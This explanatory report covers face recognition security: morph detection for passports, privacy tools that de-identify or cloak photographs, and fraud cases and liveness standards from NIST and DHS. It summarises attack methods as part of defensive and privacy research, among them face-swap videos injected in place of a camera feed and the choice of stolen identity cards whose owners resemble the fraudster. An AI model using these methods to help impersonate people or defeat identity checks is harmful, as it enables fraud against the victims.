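A passport office usually has only the submitted picture to judge at first. Single-image detectors look for traces of manipulation in it, such as ghost edges or unusual frequency patterns. In 2020, Ngan, Grother and colleagues reported in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 4* that such detectors generally missed more than 88% of morphs when they wrongly flagged 1% of genuine photographs.

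The best detectors have become much better at catching morphs made with software whose output they were trained on. NIST stated in August 2025 that they can catch up to 100% of these morphs at the same 1% false alarm rate. On morphs from unfamiliar software, the detection rate can fall well below 40%. An attacker can choose the software, so the lower figure is a better guide to security.

Detectors also have trouble with printed and scanned images. Paulo and colleagues printed 204 genuine photographs and 5,483 morphs, scanned them, and ran eight detectors trained only on digital images. The table shows the match rate on ArcFace and the detectors' average equal error rate, which is the error rate when the share of morphs missed equals the share of genuine photographs flagged. Random guessing would give an equal error rate of 50%.

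| Morphing method | ArcFace match rate, digital | After printing and scanning | Detection error, digital | After printing and scanning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCV (landmark) | 95.6% | 98.8% | 9.3% | 22.5% |
| FaceMorpher (landmark) | 89.8% | 93.9% | 0.7% | 25.9% |
| WebMorph (landmark) | 98.4% | 98.8% | 15.3% | 37.1% |
| MIPGAN-I (GAN) | 77.0% | 90.2% | 18.1% | 53.3% |
| MIPGAN-II (GAN) | 70.8% | 89.2% | 16.8% | 51.6% |
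| MorDIFF (diffusion) | 92.3% | 96.1% | 5.8% | 60.7% |

Printing destroys the fine traces that detectors rely on but leaves the broad facial structure that recognisers use. It raised the average detection error across all the methods from 11.0% to 41.9%. FD-MAD's error rose from 5.1% to 77.5%, so it mostly ranked genuine photographs as more suspicious than morphs. The best detector, SelfMAD++, which is trained on simulated general traces of morphing instead of the marks of particular programs, rose from 1.1% to 7.3%.

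Detectors can be trained to detect printed morphs. When Zhang and colleagues trained theirs on printed morphs of the type under test, equal error rates stayed below 7%. But when they trained on morphs made with one landmark method and tested on morphs made with the other, error rates on prints were 24% to 44%. In the 2020 NIST test, most detectors made the opposite error from FD-MAD, flagging nearly all scanned photographs, including genuine ones.

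### Comparing it with a live photograph

At a border gate, the system also has a trusted picture of the traveller, which differential detectors compare with the passport photograph. Some feed the difference between the two images' embeddings to a classifier. Others try to subtract the traveller's face from the passport photograph and check whether another person's face remains.

Jin, Nishigaki and Ohki (2026), in *Face Re-morphing*, propose blending the two pictures again. With *D* for the document photograph, *L* for the live one and *R* for the new blend, they calculate

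Δs = cos(L, R) − cos(D, L)

If the document shows only the traveller, a further blend should change little. If it is a morph, the blend adds more of the traveller and the similarity should rise. The reported results on AMSL, a standard set of morphs, are favourable. However, if *R* fell exactly midway between the other two embeddings, cos(L, R) would follow from cos(D, L) by the square-root formula above, and Δs would add nothing to the ordinary similarity score. The method can therefore help only where the embeddings of real blends do not fall exactly midway.

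Differential detection handles unfamiliar morphs better because it relies more on identity than on traces left by software. In August 2025, NIST reported accuracy of 72% to 90% for the best detectors across morphing programs. In 2026, Ngan reported about 72% for one of the leading algorithms, at one false alarm per 100 genuine photographs. *FATE MORPH*, NIST's running results page, last updated in January 2026, ranks detectors at a stricter three false alarms per 1,000.

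A detector that wrongly flags one genuine passport in 100 will raise mostly false alarms when morphs are rare. If 100 of a million travellers carried a morphed passport, a detector with Ngan's figures would catch 72 of them and stop about 10,000 honest travellers, so only one alarm in 140 would be correct. Ngan suggests running detectors in the background for now and investigating the flagged cases afterwards.

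### Examiners and passport offices

Human examiners have to decide whether those alarms are correct, but a morph of two people they don't know looks to them like another unfamiliar person. Zhang and colleagues showed 90 digital pictures, 15 of them genuine, to 56 people. The 14 experienced participants (morphing researchers and identity document experts) were 88% accurate, while the other 42 were 64% accurate. The inexperienced group also mistook 21% of the genuine photographs for morphs, compared with 3% for the experienced group. In a smaller test with 15 people, providing a trusted photograph for comparison raised the inexperienced group's accuracy to 81%, while the experienced group scored 86%.

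Ngan and Grother advise agencies to set a detector's threshold based on the risk and how many alarms their staff can investigate. They suggest that examiners check a flagged photograph for odd textures around the eyes and nostrils, look for traces of editing software in the image file, and compare scars, moles and ears with those in a trusted picture. At a border, officers can take a second, better live photograph. If it matches the first live photograph well but matches the photograph in a recently issued passport poorly, the passport may contain a morph. Fingerprints stored in the passport can also help, since officials usually collect them in person.

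For renewals, an agency can check for a morph by searching its own database with the new photograph. A genuine photograph should match the applicant's earlier pictures with very high scores, while a morph should score somewhat lower and may also match pictures of the other contributor. Ageing and poor image quality also lower scores, so the agency has to learn what scores are normal for its own photographs.

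Ngan and Grother consider preventing people from submitting morphs one of the most effective defences. If an official photographs each applicant and sends the picture straight to the agency, the applicant has no chance to add a second face. Applicants may have to travel far for this, but agencies could shorten the journey by authorising trained photographers at post offices and town halls.

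## Can a generated face hide a real person from recognition?

Most research on evasion aims to protect privacy. A company can collect photographs from the web, store a template for each named person and later recognise those people on camera, so some people want to share pictures that can't be used this way. One approach, de-identification, replaces the face with an invented one that neither people nor recognisers should be able to trace. The other alters the photograph so that friends still recognise the person but recognisers do not. Replacing the face can remove the information that identifies the person, but an altered photograph must keep enough of it for friends to recognise them, so it protects them only while recognisers fail to match that information correctly.

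### Replacing the face

DeepPrivacy and CIAGAN, two GAN methods from 2019 and 2020, cut the face out of a photograph and generate a new one in its place. Both generators receive the rest of the picture. DeepPrivacy's also receives a description of the pose, while CIAGAN's receives the positions of facial landmarks and a code that sets the new identity. Neither receives the pixels of the original face, so any likeness to it has to come from the surroundings, the pose or the landmarks.

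Moosavi Khorzooghi and Nilizadeh (2022), in *Examining StyleGAN as a Utility-Preserving Face De-identification Method*, use StyleGAN's style mixing instead. They find a latent code that reproduces the real photograph, then generate a face using the coarsest styles from that code and the rest from the code of an invented face. Their "StyleGAN 0-3" version takes styles 0 to 3, which control pose and general face shape, from the real person and styles 4 to 17 from the invented one. Raising the second number in the version's name keeps more of the real face.

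Le and Carlsson (2022), in *StyleID*, looked for the parts of the latent code that matter most to identity. They changed parts of a code and measured how far the face's embedding moved and how much 40 attributes, such as glasses and smiling, changed with it. With both changes rescaled to the same range, the score is

score = change in identity − 1.25 × change in attributes

The middle layers held most of the identity. Le and Carlsson then trained a small network to blend the real person's code with that of an invented face:

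new code = α × (real code) + (1 − α) × (invented code)

α has a separate value between 0 and 1 for each number in the code. Training pushes the new face's embedding away from the real person's. It also keeps the new code close to the code of an example picture, made by software that pastes invented features into the original photograph and leaves the background unchanged.

### Keeping age, pose and expression

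A de-identified picture is more useful if it keeps the person's apparent age, pose and expression, but these attributes also help to identify the person. Moosavi Khorzooghi and Nilizadeh measured this trade-off on 5,007 photographs of 200 celebrities. They mixed each photograph with each of 20 generated faces at nine mixing levels, which gave about 900,000 pictures, and used the commercial service Face++ to compare attributes before and after mixing.

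A separate test used a classifier trained on FaceNet embeddings of de-identified pictures, labelled with the celebrities' names, to name the people in other de-identified pictures. Random guessing would be right 0.5% of the time. In the table, the attacker's classifier was trained on pictures made with the same method and mixing level as the test pictures.

| Method | Same gender | Same emotion | Average age difference | Correctly named |
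|---|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN 0-0 | 47% | 51% | 19 years | 1.9% |
| StyleGAN 0-3 | 88% | 73% | 16 years | 18.6% |
| StyleGAN 0-4 | 94% | 77% | 13 years | 34.2% |
| StyleGAN 0-5 | 96% | 80% | 10 years | 63.4% |
| StyleGAN 0-8 | 98% | 84% | 5 years | 99.3% |
| CIAGAN | 81% | 52% | 10 years | 31.2% |
| DeepPrivacy | 89% | 60% | 10 years | 30.1% |

The steep rise between 0-3 and 0-5 fits Le and Carlsson's finding about the middle layers, which begin at style 4. Above 0-3, each extra style slightly improves the match in gender and emotion but greatly increases the risk that the person will be identified.

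Moosavi Khorzooghi and Nilizadeh concluded that StyleGAN 0-3 and 0-4 protect privacy at least as well as the older DeepPrivacy and CIAGAN. But the test they relied on for StyleGAN was harder for the attacker, who trained on pictures made at one mixing level and had to identify people in pictures made at other levels. When the attacker knows the level, 0-3 still protects better than DeepPrivacy, but 0-4 does slightly worse. StyleGAN also redraws the background, which DeepPrivacy and CIAGAN keep, so some of its advantage may come from hiding the surroundings rather than the face.

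Face++ compared each de-identified picture with photographs of the real person. Pictures made with StyleGAN 0-3 evaded recognition far more often than those made with DeepPrivacy or CIAGAN, and StyleGAN 0-4 did about as well as DeepPrivacy.

Human viewers found the faces much harder to trace. In the study, 153 people looked at pairs of pictures and judged whether both showed the same person. When the pictures did show the same person, viewers recognised this in 71% of cases with unaltered photographs but in only 12% to 24% with de-identified ones. Across all pairs, including those of different people, viewers were right 49% to 56% of the time on de-identified faces, about the same as guessing. The paper is inconsistent about which of the 12% and 24% figures belongs to StyleGAN 0-5 and which to DeepPrivacy, but its abstract says StyleGAN 0-5's faces were easier to match.

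When asked how they would hide other people in a group photograph, 46 participants picked face replacement as their first choice, 44 picked blurring, and the rest picked removing the people or covering them with emojis. Some disliked face replacement because it seemed "creepy" or dishonest.

StyleID's results also show traces of identity. Le and Carlsson used Microsoft's face service to search about 5,000 people for the person behind each de-identified picture. The right person ranked 1,027th on average with StyleID and 925th with DeepPrivacy. Random ordering would put the right person at about 2,500th on average, so the pictures still narrowed the search. When ArcFace compared pairs of pictures, a pair from the same person scored higher than a pair from different people 71% of the time with StyleID and 85% with DeepPrivacy, where 50% would mean that no trace remained.

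### Recovering the original identity

Newer methods make the real person harder to identify. *NullFace* (2025) reduced re-identification to about 0.1% of pictures by changing the whole face. Trying to undo the change by applying its opposite raised the rate only to about 0.3%.

Some methods let an authorised person restore the original face with a key. *Secure and reversible face anonymization with diffusion models* (2025) compares three earlier methods of this kind at a false match rate of 0.1%, meaning that the recogniser wrongly matches 0.1% of pairs of different people. Between 0.1% and 1.7% of the anonymised faces still matched the original person, depending on the method and the recogniser. The best results equal the false match rate, and the worst are about 17 times that rate. A reversible method must keep enough information to rebuild the face, so its protection lasts only as long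 as the key remains secret.

An anonymised face may be recoverable even if the anonymisation method wasn't designed to be reversible. *Fantômas* (2022) trained a model to reverse anonymised faces and succeeded in 11 of 15 cases. The model did much worse on pictures from a method other than the one used in training, so an attacker benefits from knowing which software made them. The study advises designers to remove and replace identifying information, because an attacker can reconstruct or invert a face that has only been obscured.

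### Altering the photograph before de-identification

Many replacement methods use a recogniser to establish whose face they have to hide. In *Adversarial Attacks and Identity Leakage in De-Identification Systems*, Rosberg, Englund and colleagues (2026) tested whether an attacker could exploit this. They attacked FIVA, which uses ArcFace to embed the original face, chooses a fake identity at some distance from that embedding, and generates a face with the fake identity. If an attacker first alters the photograph so that ArcFace produces the wrong embedding, FIVA chooses a fake identity at a distance from the wrong embedding, and the generated face may still match the real person.

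Rosberg and colleagues applied ten kinds of alteration, including faint noise, artificial snow and fog, to faces from the video collection FaceForensics++. They calculated the alterations with seven networks: ArcFace itself, five other recognisers, and a ResNet50 trained to classify everyday images. They then ran the altered pictures through FIVA and used six recognisers to compare the output with the real people. The table gives the share of de-identified faces that still matched, averaged over all the alterations and recognisers.

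| Network used to calculate the alteration | FMR 1 in 1,000 | FMR 1 in 10,000 | FMR 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (no attack) | 0.17% | 0.03% | 0.00% |
| ArcFace | 20.1% | 14.7% | 7.3% |
| ElasticFace | 8.9% | 5.4% | 1.6% |
| CosFace | 8.5% | 4.9% | 1.4% |
| MagFace | 4.3% | 2.0% | 0.4% |
| FaceNet | 1.7% | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| ResNet50 | 1.8% | 0.7% | 0.2% |

An attacker therefore does best when they know which recogniser the system uses, but they can also succeed with a similar one. Rosberg and colleagues conclude that even a dissimilar network can cause leaks, citing a 2.98% match rate with ResNet50 at an FMR of one in 10,000. That figure comes from testing the pictures with MagFace. The other five recognisers gave match rates between 0.03% and 0.49% for the same pictures, so the evidence for this claim is weak.

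Rosberg and colleagues tried two defences. Retraining FIVA's ArcFace on altered pictures roughly halved the leak in the worst case, from 20.1% to between 10.7% and 12.0%. But it also raised the average match rate without any attack, at an FMR of one in 1,000, from 0.17% to 0.98%, entirely because of matches on MagFace. Slightly blurring the picture that ArcFace receives, but not the one the generator uses, then cut the remaining leak to almost nothing at the strictest threshold. They did not test an attacker who knows about the blur and designs the alteration to survive it.

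The attacker in this study needs access to the photograph before the software de-identifies it. Someone who supplies pictures to a dataset would have that access, but not a stranger who finds a de-identified picture online. The researchers tested only FIVA, but they expect other systems that use a recogniser in this way to have the same weakness.

### Altering a photograph that friends can still recognise

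*Fawkes* is a free program for people who want to keep their own faces in their photographs. Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2020), in *Fawkes*, call the alteration a "cloak". For each photograph *x*, the program picks a photograph *t* of a very different person and searches for a faint change δ that minimises

distance between M(x + δ) and M(t), with the visible change kept below a limit

where *M* is a recogniser. A company that collects the cloaked pictures then stores the wrong embeddings under the user's name. When a street camera later captures the user's real face, its embedding is far from those stored, and the system names somebody else or nobody. Shan and colleagues reported complete success against services from Microsoft, Amazon and Face++.

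Cherepanova, Foley and colleagues (2021) point out in *LowKey* that this test used a database of only 50 pictures. Their own tool, also called LowKey, alters each photograph to move its embedding as far as possible from the original's. It works against four recognisers at once, with and without a blur, and includes the usual steps of finding and straightening the face. They altered all the stored photographs of 100 celebrities, then searched for those people with new, unaltered photographs. The Amazon database also held a million pictures of other people.

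| Search result | Unaltered photographs | Fawkes | LowKey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, correct person first | 90.5% | 74.2% | 0.1% |
| Amazon, correct person first | 93.7% | 77.5% | 0.6% |
| Amazon, correct person among the top 50 | 95.4% | 94.9% | 2.4% |

The top-50 row matters because police often review a list of candidates, and Fawkes gave almost no protection there. LowKey worked very well on both services in early 2021. Its alterations also survived blurring, because the search that produced them had taken blurring into account. This is a reason to doubt that Rosberg and colleagues' blur would stop a prepared attacker.

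Other methods hide the alteration in makeup. *Protecting Facial Privacy* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) introduced AMT-GAN, which copies makeup from a reference photograph onto the user's face while moving the face's embedding towards that of another chosen person. To keep the picture natural, such generators normally learn to turn the made-up face back into the original, but the adversarial changes disrupt this step. AMT-GAN therefore includes a second network trained to remove those changes while leaving the makeup, which is roughly what someone would need to do to defeat the protection. *DiffAM* (2024) uses a diffusion model for the same purpose, guided by text as well as a reference picture.

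Matching another person is an odd measure of privacy, because a picture can match two people at once, as morphs do, and so may still match the user's own photographs. Parlayıcı and colleagues tested the more relevant outcome, whether an altered photograph stops matching its owner, and found that testing on whole photographs overstates the protection many methods give. A standard pixel method protected 54.8% of whole photographs, but only 24.4% of the same altered files after the straightening and cropping that systems in use apply. Protection fell less, from 92.9% to 86.0%, for a method that concentrates its changes on the face.

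When Parlayıcı and colleagues included the straightening step in the search for changes, as LowKey had, protection after cropping rose to 74.6% and 98.2%. The low figure therefore resulted from a flaw in how the pixel method had prepared its changes, and current recognisers are still vulnerable to better-prepared ones.

### Why a published photograph is at a disadvantage

*Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021) raises an objection that is hard to answer by improving cloaks. Once a company has copied an altered photograph, the user can no longer change that copy, and the company can keep it for years and try every new recogniser on it. The company needs only one recogniser that works, so a cloak has to defeat all future recognisers for as long as the person's face stays much the same.

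"Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition" tested Fawkes and LowKey, two public tools that alter photographs to prevent recognition, on pictures of 530 celebrities. In one experiment, a recogniser was trained to give similar embeddings to unaltered pictures of other people and versions altered with these tools. Before this training, it misidentified protected users 55% to 77% of the time, compared with 8% for everyone else. Afterwards, it misidentified protected users no more often than anyone else. A separate detector found altered pictures with 99.8% precision, so using the tools could itself draw attention.

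In another experiment, the company waited for newer recognisers. The original Fawkes, released in July 2020, worked only on the recogniser it targeted. An April 2021 update worked on several more but failed on MagFace, which had come out a month earlier. Switching to the update did not protect users who already had pictures with the old cloak. When half of a user's photographs had the old cloak and half the new one, the recogniser that the update targeted made errors only 6% of the time. LowKey worked on MagFace but failed on a recogniser that the researchers built from CLIP, a general image model that OpenAI released in January 2021.

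These experiments show only that two tools failed quickly. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues accept that someone could design a new cloak to defeat their CLIP recogniser. Their broader argument is that recognisers can improve after a photograph has been published. It applies to any alteration that leaves the person recognisable to friends, because the picture still contains the information needed to identify them, and a future recogniser may learn to use it. Makeup transfer added to a published photograph has the same weakness.

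Altering one's appearance in front of a camera is different, because the operator has to choose a recogniser first and the person being filmed can adapt to it. That advantage lasts only until somebody searches the recording again with a newer recogniser.

An attacker may also try to remove the cloak from the picture instead of improving the recogniser. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Invertible Threat*, found that several image-restoration models weakened Chameleon, a recent cloaking tool. They trained a replacement cloak against a simulated restorer, with a secret key that lets authorised users reverse the cloaking. It protected an average of 96% of photographs across ten people and eight recognisers, and resisted the restorers they tried. A restorer developed later could still defeat it.

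Radiya-Dixit and colleagues say their argument does not cover full replacement of the face. If a method deletes the face and generates a new one without using the original, even a better recogniser cannot recover the deleted features. The protection is weaker the more the new face depends on the original. StyleGAN 0-5 keeps several styles from the original, and an attacker who trained on its output identified 63% of people. DeepPrivacy's 30% identification rate suggests that hair, pose and the edges of the face also carry information. These pictures also cannot be changed after publication, so a later attack could extract more from whatever they retain of the original face.

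### Clothing, settings and other photographs

Replacing a face can leave identifying clues in the rest of the picture. A colleague may recognise a coat, an office or the other people at the table, and anyone who finds the original photograph can match its background. Moosavi Khorzooghi and Nilizadeh used different photographs of the same person in their identification test so that a shared background would not reveal the answer. They warn that replacing the face alone may not protect someone, but they did not measure how often context identifies people.

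Uncloaked photographs can weaken the protection that cloaking gives, and Shan and colleagues acknowledge that users can't control the pictures that friends, employers and government websites publish. They still reported more than 80% protection when half of a user's photographs were uncloaked, with the help of decoy accounts carrying specially altered pictures. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tested cloaking without decoys and found that a single uncloaked photograph among a user's cloaked ones broke the protection. A company could also avoid cloaked pictures by using only those posted before the first cloaking tools appeared.

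## Do these attacks work on systems in use?

Researchers tested most of the attacks described so far by giving image files to a recogniser. A bank's app adds a camera, a liveness check, a document check, limits on repeated attempts and sometimes a human reviewer, and a picture that passes the recogniser can fail at any of these. Criminals have still got through such systems. In the cases below, they mostly worked from real people's photographs or lost and stolen identity cards, and none needed a master face.

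The requirements for a false face depend on the type of fraud. Only someone posing as an enrolled customer has to obtain information about a particular person's face, because the picture must match that customer. Someone opening an account for a person who does not exist can use any invented face, as long as the document photograph and the selfie match each other. A false profile on a social network usually needs no match, because the picture is only for other users to see. A newly generated portrait suits this purpose better than a stolen photograph because a reverse image search cannot find an earlier copy.

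### Shopping accounts in Hangzhou

In autumn 2026 a court in Hangzhou, China, published the case of two offenders who had broken into other people's shopping accounts. Ma, Yu and Wang (2026), in China National Radio's *It Nods and Blinks, but It Isn't a Real Person*, report that the pair took phone numbers, profile photographs and identity details from a foreign social media app. They used face-swapping software to turn the photographs into videos of the victims nodding and blinking, and made the phone deliver these videos instead of its camera's output. They then sold the delivery addresses and the contents of the shopping baskets from the accounts. Other people also paid them to pass real-name checks falsely. The court found that they had infringed the personal information rights of many people.

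The offenders used software to animate photographs of their victims rather than inventing faces. Zhang Xiaohan, a researcher at Fudan University, told the radio station that most such attackers have a photograph of the victim, so they can pass the matching stage. The liveness check then has to stop them. For this check, apps commonly ask the user to nod, shake their head or open their mouth, or they shine coloured light from the screen onto the face. Zhang said AI videos can now imitate the right response to all of these.

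Zhang gave two reasons why the service may fail to detect the attack. There is no guarantee that camera data from cheap or modified phones is free of tampering, and a service may be unable to run elaborate checks on every login. An employee of a large bank told the station that its remote checks also examine image noise, the consistency of light and shadow, skin texture and depth.

Wei Jiaqi of the security company Tianyi similarly concluded in Science and Technology Daily's *"AI Faces" Pass Verification* (2026) that the case exposes the weakness of relying on requested movements alone, and does not mean that face recognition has stopped working. Neither report gives the number of accounts entered or of failed attempts, so the case shows that the attack can work but not how often it does.

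### Bank accounts in Hong Kong and the United States

In 2023, Hong Kong police arrested six people over accounts and loans in other people's names. According to The Standard's *Six arrested for defrauding HK$200,000 using deepfake face swap program*, the gang used identity cards stolen from at least eight people to open 54 bank accounts and apply for up to 90 loans. When a lender asked for a face check, they used a face-swapping program. The South China Morning Post reported that at least 20 of the loan applications involved face-swapping. Lenders granted only four loans, worth HK$200,000 (about US$26,000), but they may have refused the others for ordinary financial reasons rather than because of the face checks.

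A later gang altered the identity card as well. The South China Morning Post reported that between September 2024 and April 2025, its members blended their own features into the photographs on identity cards reported lost, then uploaded the altered cards with selfies. They opened accounts and applied for loans and credit cards. Police arrested 22 people and said the case involved more than HK$190 million (about US$24 million).

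The blended photographs resemble morphs, but a morph in a passport has to match two people, while these only had to match the selfie, which could show a gang member's own living face. They did not have to match the real cardholder because the banks had no record of that person's face. Francis Fong, honorary president of the Hong Kong Information Technology Federation, told the South China Morning Post that banks have no way to verify the faces of everyone in Hong Kong, so in his view false details that agree with one another can fool an electronic check.

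Invented faces are most useful for enrolling people who do not exist. FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime unit, warned banks about deepfakes in a November 2024 alert. Criminals had used AI-generated identity documents to open funnel accounts, which collect and pass on the proceeds of fraud, according to The Paypers' *FinCEN warns financial institutions of deepfake media fraud schemes*. Banks mostly discovered the false images when they rechecked the documents used to open the accounts.

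One of the nine warning signs in FinCEN's alert is a customer photograph that a reverse image search finds in an online gallery of AI-generated faces, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *FinCEN Warns of Criminal Use of Deepfake Technology to Circumvent Controls* (2024). A fraudster can use such a portrait without optimising it against a face recogniser, but still needs a convincing document and, if the bank asks for live video, a way to animate the portrait.

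### Liveness checks

A liveness check, technically called presentation attack detection (PAD), is meant to reject a false face even when it matches perfectly. *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios* (Howard, Plesh and colleagues, 2026) divides these checks into active and passive. Active checks require the user to do something in real time, such as blink or turn their head, while passive checks analyse an image or video without requiring any action.

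PAD has its own error rates. The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the share of attacks that the check classifies as genuine, and the bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the share of genuine users that it classifies as attacks. They correspond to false acceptance and false rejection. A check can reach an APCER of zero by rejecting everybody, so one rate means little without the other.

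The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) measured both in its 2025 Remote Identity Validation Rally (RIVR), which also tested document checks and the matching of selfies to identity documents. DHS set a minimum standard and a stricter goal for each measure. The next table shows how many systems met at least the minimum, using results from two Biometric Update articles, *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* and *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*.

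| Check | Systems tested | Accepted enough genuine users or documents | Stopped enough attacks or forgeries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active liveness | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| Passive liveness | 12 | 8 | 1 |
| Identity documents | 7 | 3 | 2 |

Most of the passive liveness checks were convenient for genuine users but let too many attacks through. The exception was Paravision's, which accepted 1.7% of attacks and rejected fewer than 0.5% of genuine users. Idemia Public Security's active check accepted 3.3% of attacks and rejected 4.8% of genuine users. At these rates, with 10,000 genuine customers and 100 attackers, Paravision's check would turn away fewer than 50 customers and admit about two attackers, while Idemia's would turn away 480 customers and admit about three attackers. Another active check stopped every attack but rejected about 6% of genuine users, slightly above the 5% standard.

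An earlier DHS test found an even wider spread. Two active and two passive systems stopped every attack, while one had an error rate of 88% on screens and printouts, according to Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T's RIVTD biometrics assessment*. The median was 2%. Having a liveness check is therefore weak evidence that a service is hard to fool.

These checks reject more genuine users in poor conditions. Howard and colleagues tested nine commercial passive systems on genuine photographs of 634 volunteers, taken with three models of smartphone. The vendors had set each system to reject about 1% of genuine users. In office lighting, seven of the nine rejected fewer than 3% on every phone. That number fell to four when an app took the selfie automatically, without help from staff, and to one in near darkness. One system rejected almost nobody in office light but 66% of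 iPhone photographs in the dark. Across all nine, low light raised the odds of a wrong rejection about fourfold.

The study included no attacks, so it does not show whether dim light also helps an impostor. But it shows why operators may be tempted to loosen a liveness check or let customers bypass it. If a service sends rejected customers to an easier procedure, an attacker can try to get rejected to reach that procedure.

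### False video in place of the camera

An injection attack, like the one in Hangzhou, bypasses the camera, so the video has no screen glare or paper edges for a presentation attack detector to find, though it may contain other traces of forgery. The RIVR results above measure resistance to presentation attacks, not to injected video. In September 2026, DHS announced that it was extending the tests to deepfakes and AI-generated identity documents (Kimery, 2026, *DHS expands RIVR testing to deepfakes, AI-generated IDs*). The new round also includes a track for sharing deepfake data (Newsroom America, 2026).

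NIST added controls for injected and forged media when it revised its 2020 rules for proving identity online. The new *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) states that comparing a face with a stored one does not prevent these attacks. A liveness check gives some protection because the attacker has to both insert the video into the connection and make it pass the check, but NIST does not consider this enough to cover every case.

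The guidelines therefore require identity services to look for signs that the images do not come from a real camera, such as the use of a virtual camera or a modified phone. Services must also use authenticated, protected connections and analyse all submitted media for signs of forgery. NIST recommends, but does not require, that they authenticate the camera itself or obtain technical proof that the device is trustworthy. Doing so would address the weakness Zhang described, though it could exclude people with older phones.

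It is still hard to establish how well these defences work. In April 2026, NIST was looking for a researcher to improve how real-time deepfake detection and injection prevention are measured, according to Michigan Tech's *PREP0003810 Research Associate* (2026).

### The recogniser and the document

An attacker who gets past the liveness check with somebody else's face still needs a match. Kilany and Mahfouz (2026), in *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems*, note that attackers rarely have access to a recogniser's internals, because its designers usually keep them private. The strongest black-box results nearly removed this obstacle. Faces that Kim and colleagues built from 100 similarity scores passed Amazon's strict threshold more than 90% of the time, but only as image files, and the attack depended on the service returning those scores.

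NIST requires a false match rate of at most one in 10,000 and a false non-match rate of at most one in 100 for one-to-one face comparisons. In RIVR's matching test, ten of the 16 systems met all of DHS's minimum standards. But the median system falsely matched people of similar demographics about 11 times as often as randomly chosen people, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field*. Only seven of the 16 had acceptable false match rates for impostors of similar demographics. A thief with many stolen cards to choose from could therefore raise the chance of a false match considerably, without generating a face, by picking a card whose owner is of the same sex, age and origin.

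NIST also limits differences in FMR between groups. If the overall rate is one in 10,000, no group's rate may exceed 1.25 in 10,000. In Grother's results for strangers of the same sex, age and origin, a single recogniser's FMR ranged from one in 16,000 to one in 72. This suggests the limit would be very hard to meet if a service measured each group's rate by comparing its members only with one another.

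The document check has to establish that the photograph on the card is the one the authorities put there. Even a perfect match between card and selfie does not establish this, as the Hong Kong case shows. RIVR tested document checks on genuine licences from Maryland and California and on forgeries supplied by a DHS laboratory. Only one of the seven systems met the standards for both genuine and forged documents. Another rejected 0.6% of genuine documents but accepted 13.8% of forgeries. The worst rejected more than 97% of genuine documents and accepted more than 10% of forgeries.

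These failures matter more for false enrolment than for breaking into an existing account, where the service can compare the face with a template it already holds. NIST sets a fairly loose limit for automated document checks, which may accept up to one forgery in ten and reject up to one genuine document in ten. It also requires the service to photograph the document live during the application and check that it is physically present, which makes it harder to submit an edited image file.

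Using the same generated face twice can also expose the fraud. NIST allows a service to search its existing customers for each new applicant's face, provided that no more than one search in 1,000 wrongly finds another person. If a gang used one generated face for many accounts, such a search should connect them. NIST requires a member of staff to check a match before the service refuses an applicant because of it, since the applicant might be an existing customer's twin.

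### Repeated attempts

Attackers can work on remote checks in private and take their time. *Face Presentation Attack Detection* (2022) points out that attacks on online identity checks are cheap and repeatable. Limiting attempts is therefore as important as reducing the error rate of a single check.

NIST requires that fewer than 7% of impostor presentation attacks succeed against a remote face check. Suppose that an attack succeeds exactly 7% of the time and that attempts are independent. The chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

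1 − (1 − 0.07)^n

which is 20% for three attempts and 52% for ten. Real attempts are not independent. A fake that a system rejects for some lasting fault will probably fail again, but an attacker who can see that it failed may also improve it before the next try.

An attacker with master faces would have to try many accounts, because each face matches few people. On Amazon's service, at an FMR of one in 10,000, five master faces matched about one photograph in 700. If a liveness check let through 7% of those matches, the five faces would open about one account in 10,000. The attacker would need the other login details for all those accounts and would make about 50,000 attempts for each success. Someone with a photograph of the account holder, like the offenders in Hangzhou, has a far better chance on each attempt.

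NIST requires services to defend enrolment against automated attacks, and recommends that they recognise returning devices and watch for unusual bursts of activity. Limiting attempts on each account would not be enough against a master face, since the attacker could try five pictures on one account and then move on to the next. The service also has to detect when the same device or face appears repeatedly across accounts.

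### Detecting generated images

Software can also look for signs that a generator made an image. It does not compare the face with anyone else's, so in principle it can catch an invented applicant whose card and selfie match perfectly. Like morph detectors, it learns from the fakes available during training and may miss those made with unfamiliar software.

NIST requires identity services to test their detectors on both genuine and forged media, and to document which kinds of forgery they used and how many the detector missed. The results can help a bank choose a supplier, but a low miss rate applies only to the forgeries in the test. In separate guidance for forensic laboratories, NIST calls for retesting periodically against new threats and after every software update. It also offers a Deepfake Challenge Kit, a sample of authentic and manipulated media that examiners can use to practise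 testing their tools.

Wei recommends testing face checks against the newest generators, unknown forgery methods and combinations of attacks. Testers can make new fakes with current generators, but they cannot include methods that do not exist yet. It is therefore safer to treat a detector's result as one reason to investigate an applicant than as proof that a face is real. NIST recommends that people review automated decisions to catch the detector's mistakes.

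### Human reviewers

Comparing two faces and judging whether an image is genuine are different skills, and a reviewer may do either or both. NIST requires services to train and test the staff who compare faces, retest them every year, and include relatives, twins and similar-looking people in the training. A reviewer trained this way could often stop a master face, but in the Hangzhou case a reviewer who only compared faces would have seen the right person's face.

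Researchers say that structured training can greatly improve people's ability to recognise generated faces, according to *What happens when AI detectors fail?* (Pal, 2026). This training is most relevant to false profiles and invented applicants, where the whole face is generated. For altered video of a real person, NIST wants staff to look for other signs, such as delays, sound that does not match the picture, and patches of skin that differ in tone or sharpness.

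Live video calls are also vulnerable. DHS, which holds immigration interviews online, has warned that common video platforms let a participant substitute a false camera feed without alerting the others, according to Biometric Update's *DHS fears digital injection attacks, seeks solution to secure live video streams*. For supervised video checks, NIST requires unpredictable requests, such as asking the applicant to move an object between the camera and their face. An attacker who prepared a video in advance cannot anticipate these requests. An attacker using a program that alters their face during the call could still respond, so the reviewer has to watch for errors in the altered face as they do.

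### Credentials that do not depend on a picture

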